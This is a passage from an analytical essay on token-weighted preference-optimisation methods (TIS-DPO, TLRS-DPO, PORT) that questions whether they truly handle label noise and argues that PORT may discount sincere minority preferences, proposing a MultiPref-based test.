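Ji and Wan attribute this to the method reducing the influence of risky tokens, but their formula increases that influence by pushing these tokens' probabilities down harder than DPO does. This makes sense when the label is correct, because if the model has started to favor "Sydney", the penalty counteracts that.

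When the label is flipped, the rejected response names Canberra. If the model has learned the right answer from other pairs, "Canberra" is the kind of token that exceeds the threshold, so the penalty adds to the damage from the flipped label. TIS-DPO would instead give "Canberra" less weight in that pair.

TLRS-DPO's smaller loss therefore needs another explanation. The penalty may keep the model closer to its starting point, which would limit how much it can learn from any label, right or wrong. Applying the same penalty to randomly chosen tokens would test this, but Ji and Wan don't report such an experiment. Two methods can treat the crucial word in a flipped pair in opposite ways and both do better than DPO, which suggests that smaller losses aren't good evidence for either method's account of noise.

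### Wrong labels and uneven credit

Token weights could be solving the problem of how to divide credit within a response, which is separate from label noise and would remain if every label were correct. A preferred answer can contain a false sentence, and a rejected one can contain several true ones, but DPO trains on every sentence according to the response's overall label. Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use such cases to motivate their methods.

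If a developer knew that a label was flipped, the best repair would be to flip it back, because lowering the weight of the most influential tokens would still train every token in the wrong direction. Token weights make more sense when the developer can't tell which labels are wrong, or when a correct label fits some parts of a response better than others.

Separating these benefits requires results with and without added flips. TIS-DPO's 22-point lead without added flips suggests that much of its success comes from dividing credit better. TLRS-DPO also led DPO by 10.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 before Ji and Wan added any flips. Zhu and colleagues report no such comparison for PORT. Its lead over DPO in safety was 11 points at 20% flips and 15 points at 40%, so much of that lead might remain without added flips.

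### When a surprising label is a sincere one

Random flips are the easiest kind of error to resist because they don't form a consistent pattern. A model can learn the right pattern from the majority of labels and then give the exceptions less weight. Zhu and colleagues also tested a more realistic version, in which labels were flipped more often for closely matched pairs. At the highest noise setting, PORT's safety rate was 49%, compared with 38% for DPO. But these simulated annotators all share one true ranking of the responses and differ only by mistake.

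Real minorities have their own consistent preferences, and PORT cannot tell a sincere but unusual choice from a slip. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues on 128 pairs shows how it treats unexpected labels. They split the pairs in half by how much higher the untrained model ranked the tokens of the truly better response. DPO learned both halves at about the same speed, while PORT learned much more slowly from the half in which the model had little or no initial preference. A separate reward model agreed with the labels on 59% of those pairs and 83% of the others. The researchers conclude that slower learning was appropriate for the unclear pairs. But these would also include many pairs on which people sincerely disagree, and many from which the model has the most to learn.

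In the clearer half of the 128 pairs, the average difference in ranks was 0.37. Suppose that, for the annotators divided over "mate", the model assigns chatty wording a lower likelihood than formal wording by that much at every position. With PORT's settings, a label for the chatty answer gets a weight of 1.34 and a label for the formal one gets 1.68. A 60% majority for the chatty answer would then have 55% of the influence at the start of training, while a 60% majority for the formal answer would have 65%.

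So PORT favors whichever side prefers text the model already assigns a high probability, even if that side is the minority. The shift is modest in this example, but it has the same direction on every such pair, so more data won't average it out. Pretrained models predict African American English less well than standard English, so labels that prefer a response in that dialect would tend to lose influence.

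None of these studies tests the methods on pairs that several real people labeled. MultiPref would allow such a test because it records four annotators' separate choices for each pair. Researchers could train on one randomly chosen label per pair, with and without token weights, and compare the model's predicted preferences with how all four annotators voted. A method that only removes mistakes should bring the predictions closer to the vote, both on pairs where annotators agree and on pairs that divide them. If the method discounts minority opinions, its predictions on divisive pairs will be too confident. Asking some of the annotators to judge the same pairs again would show how many of the minority labels were mistakes.
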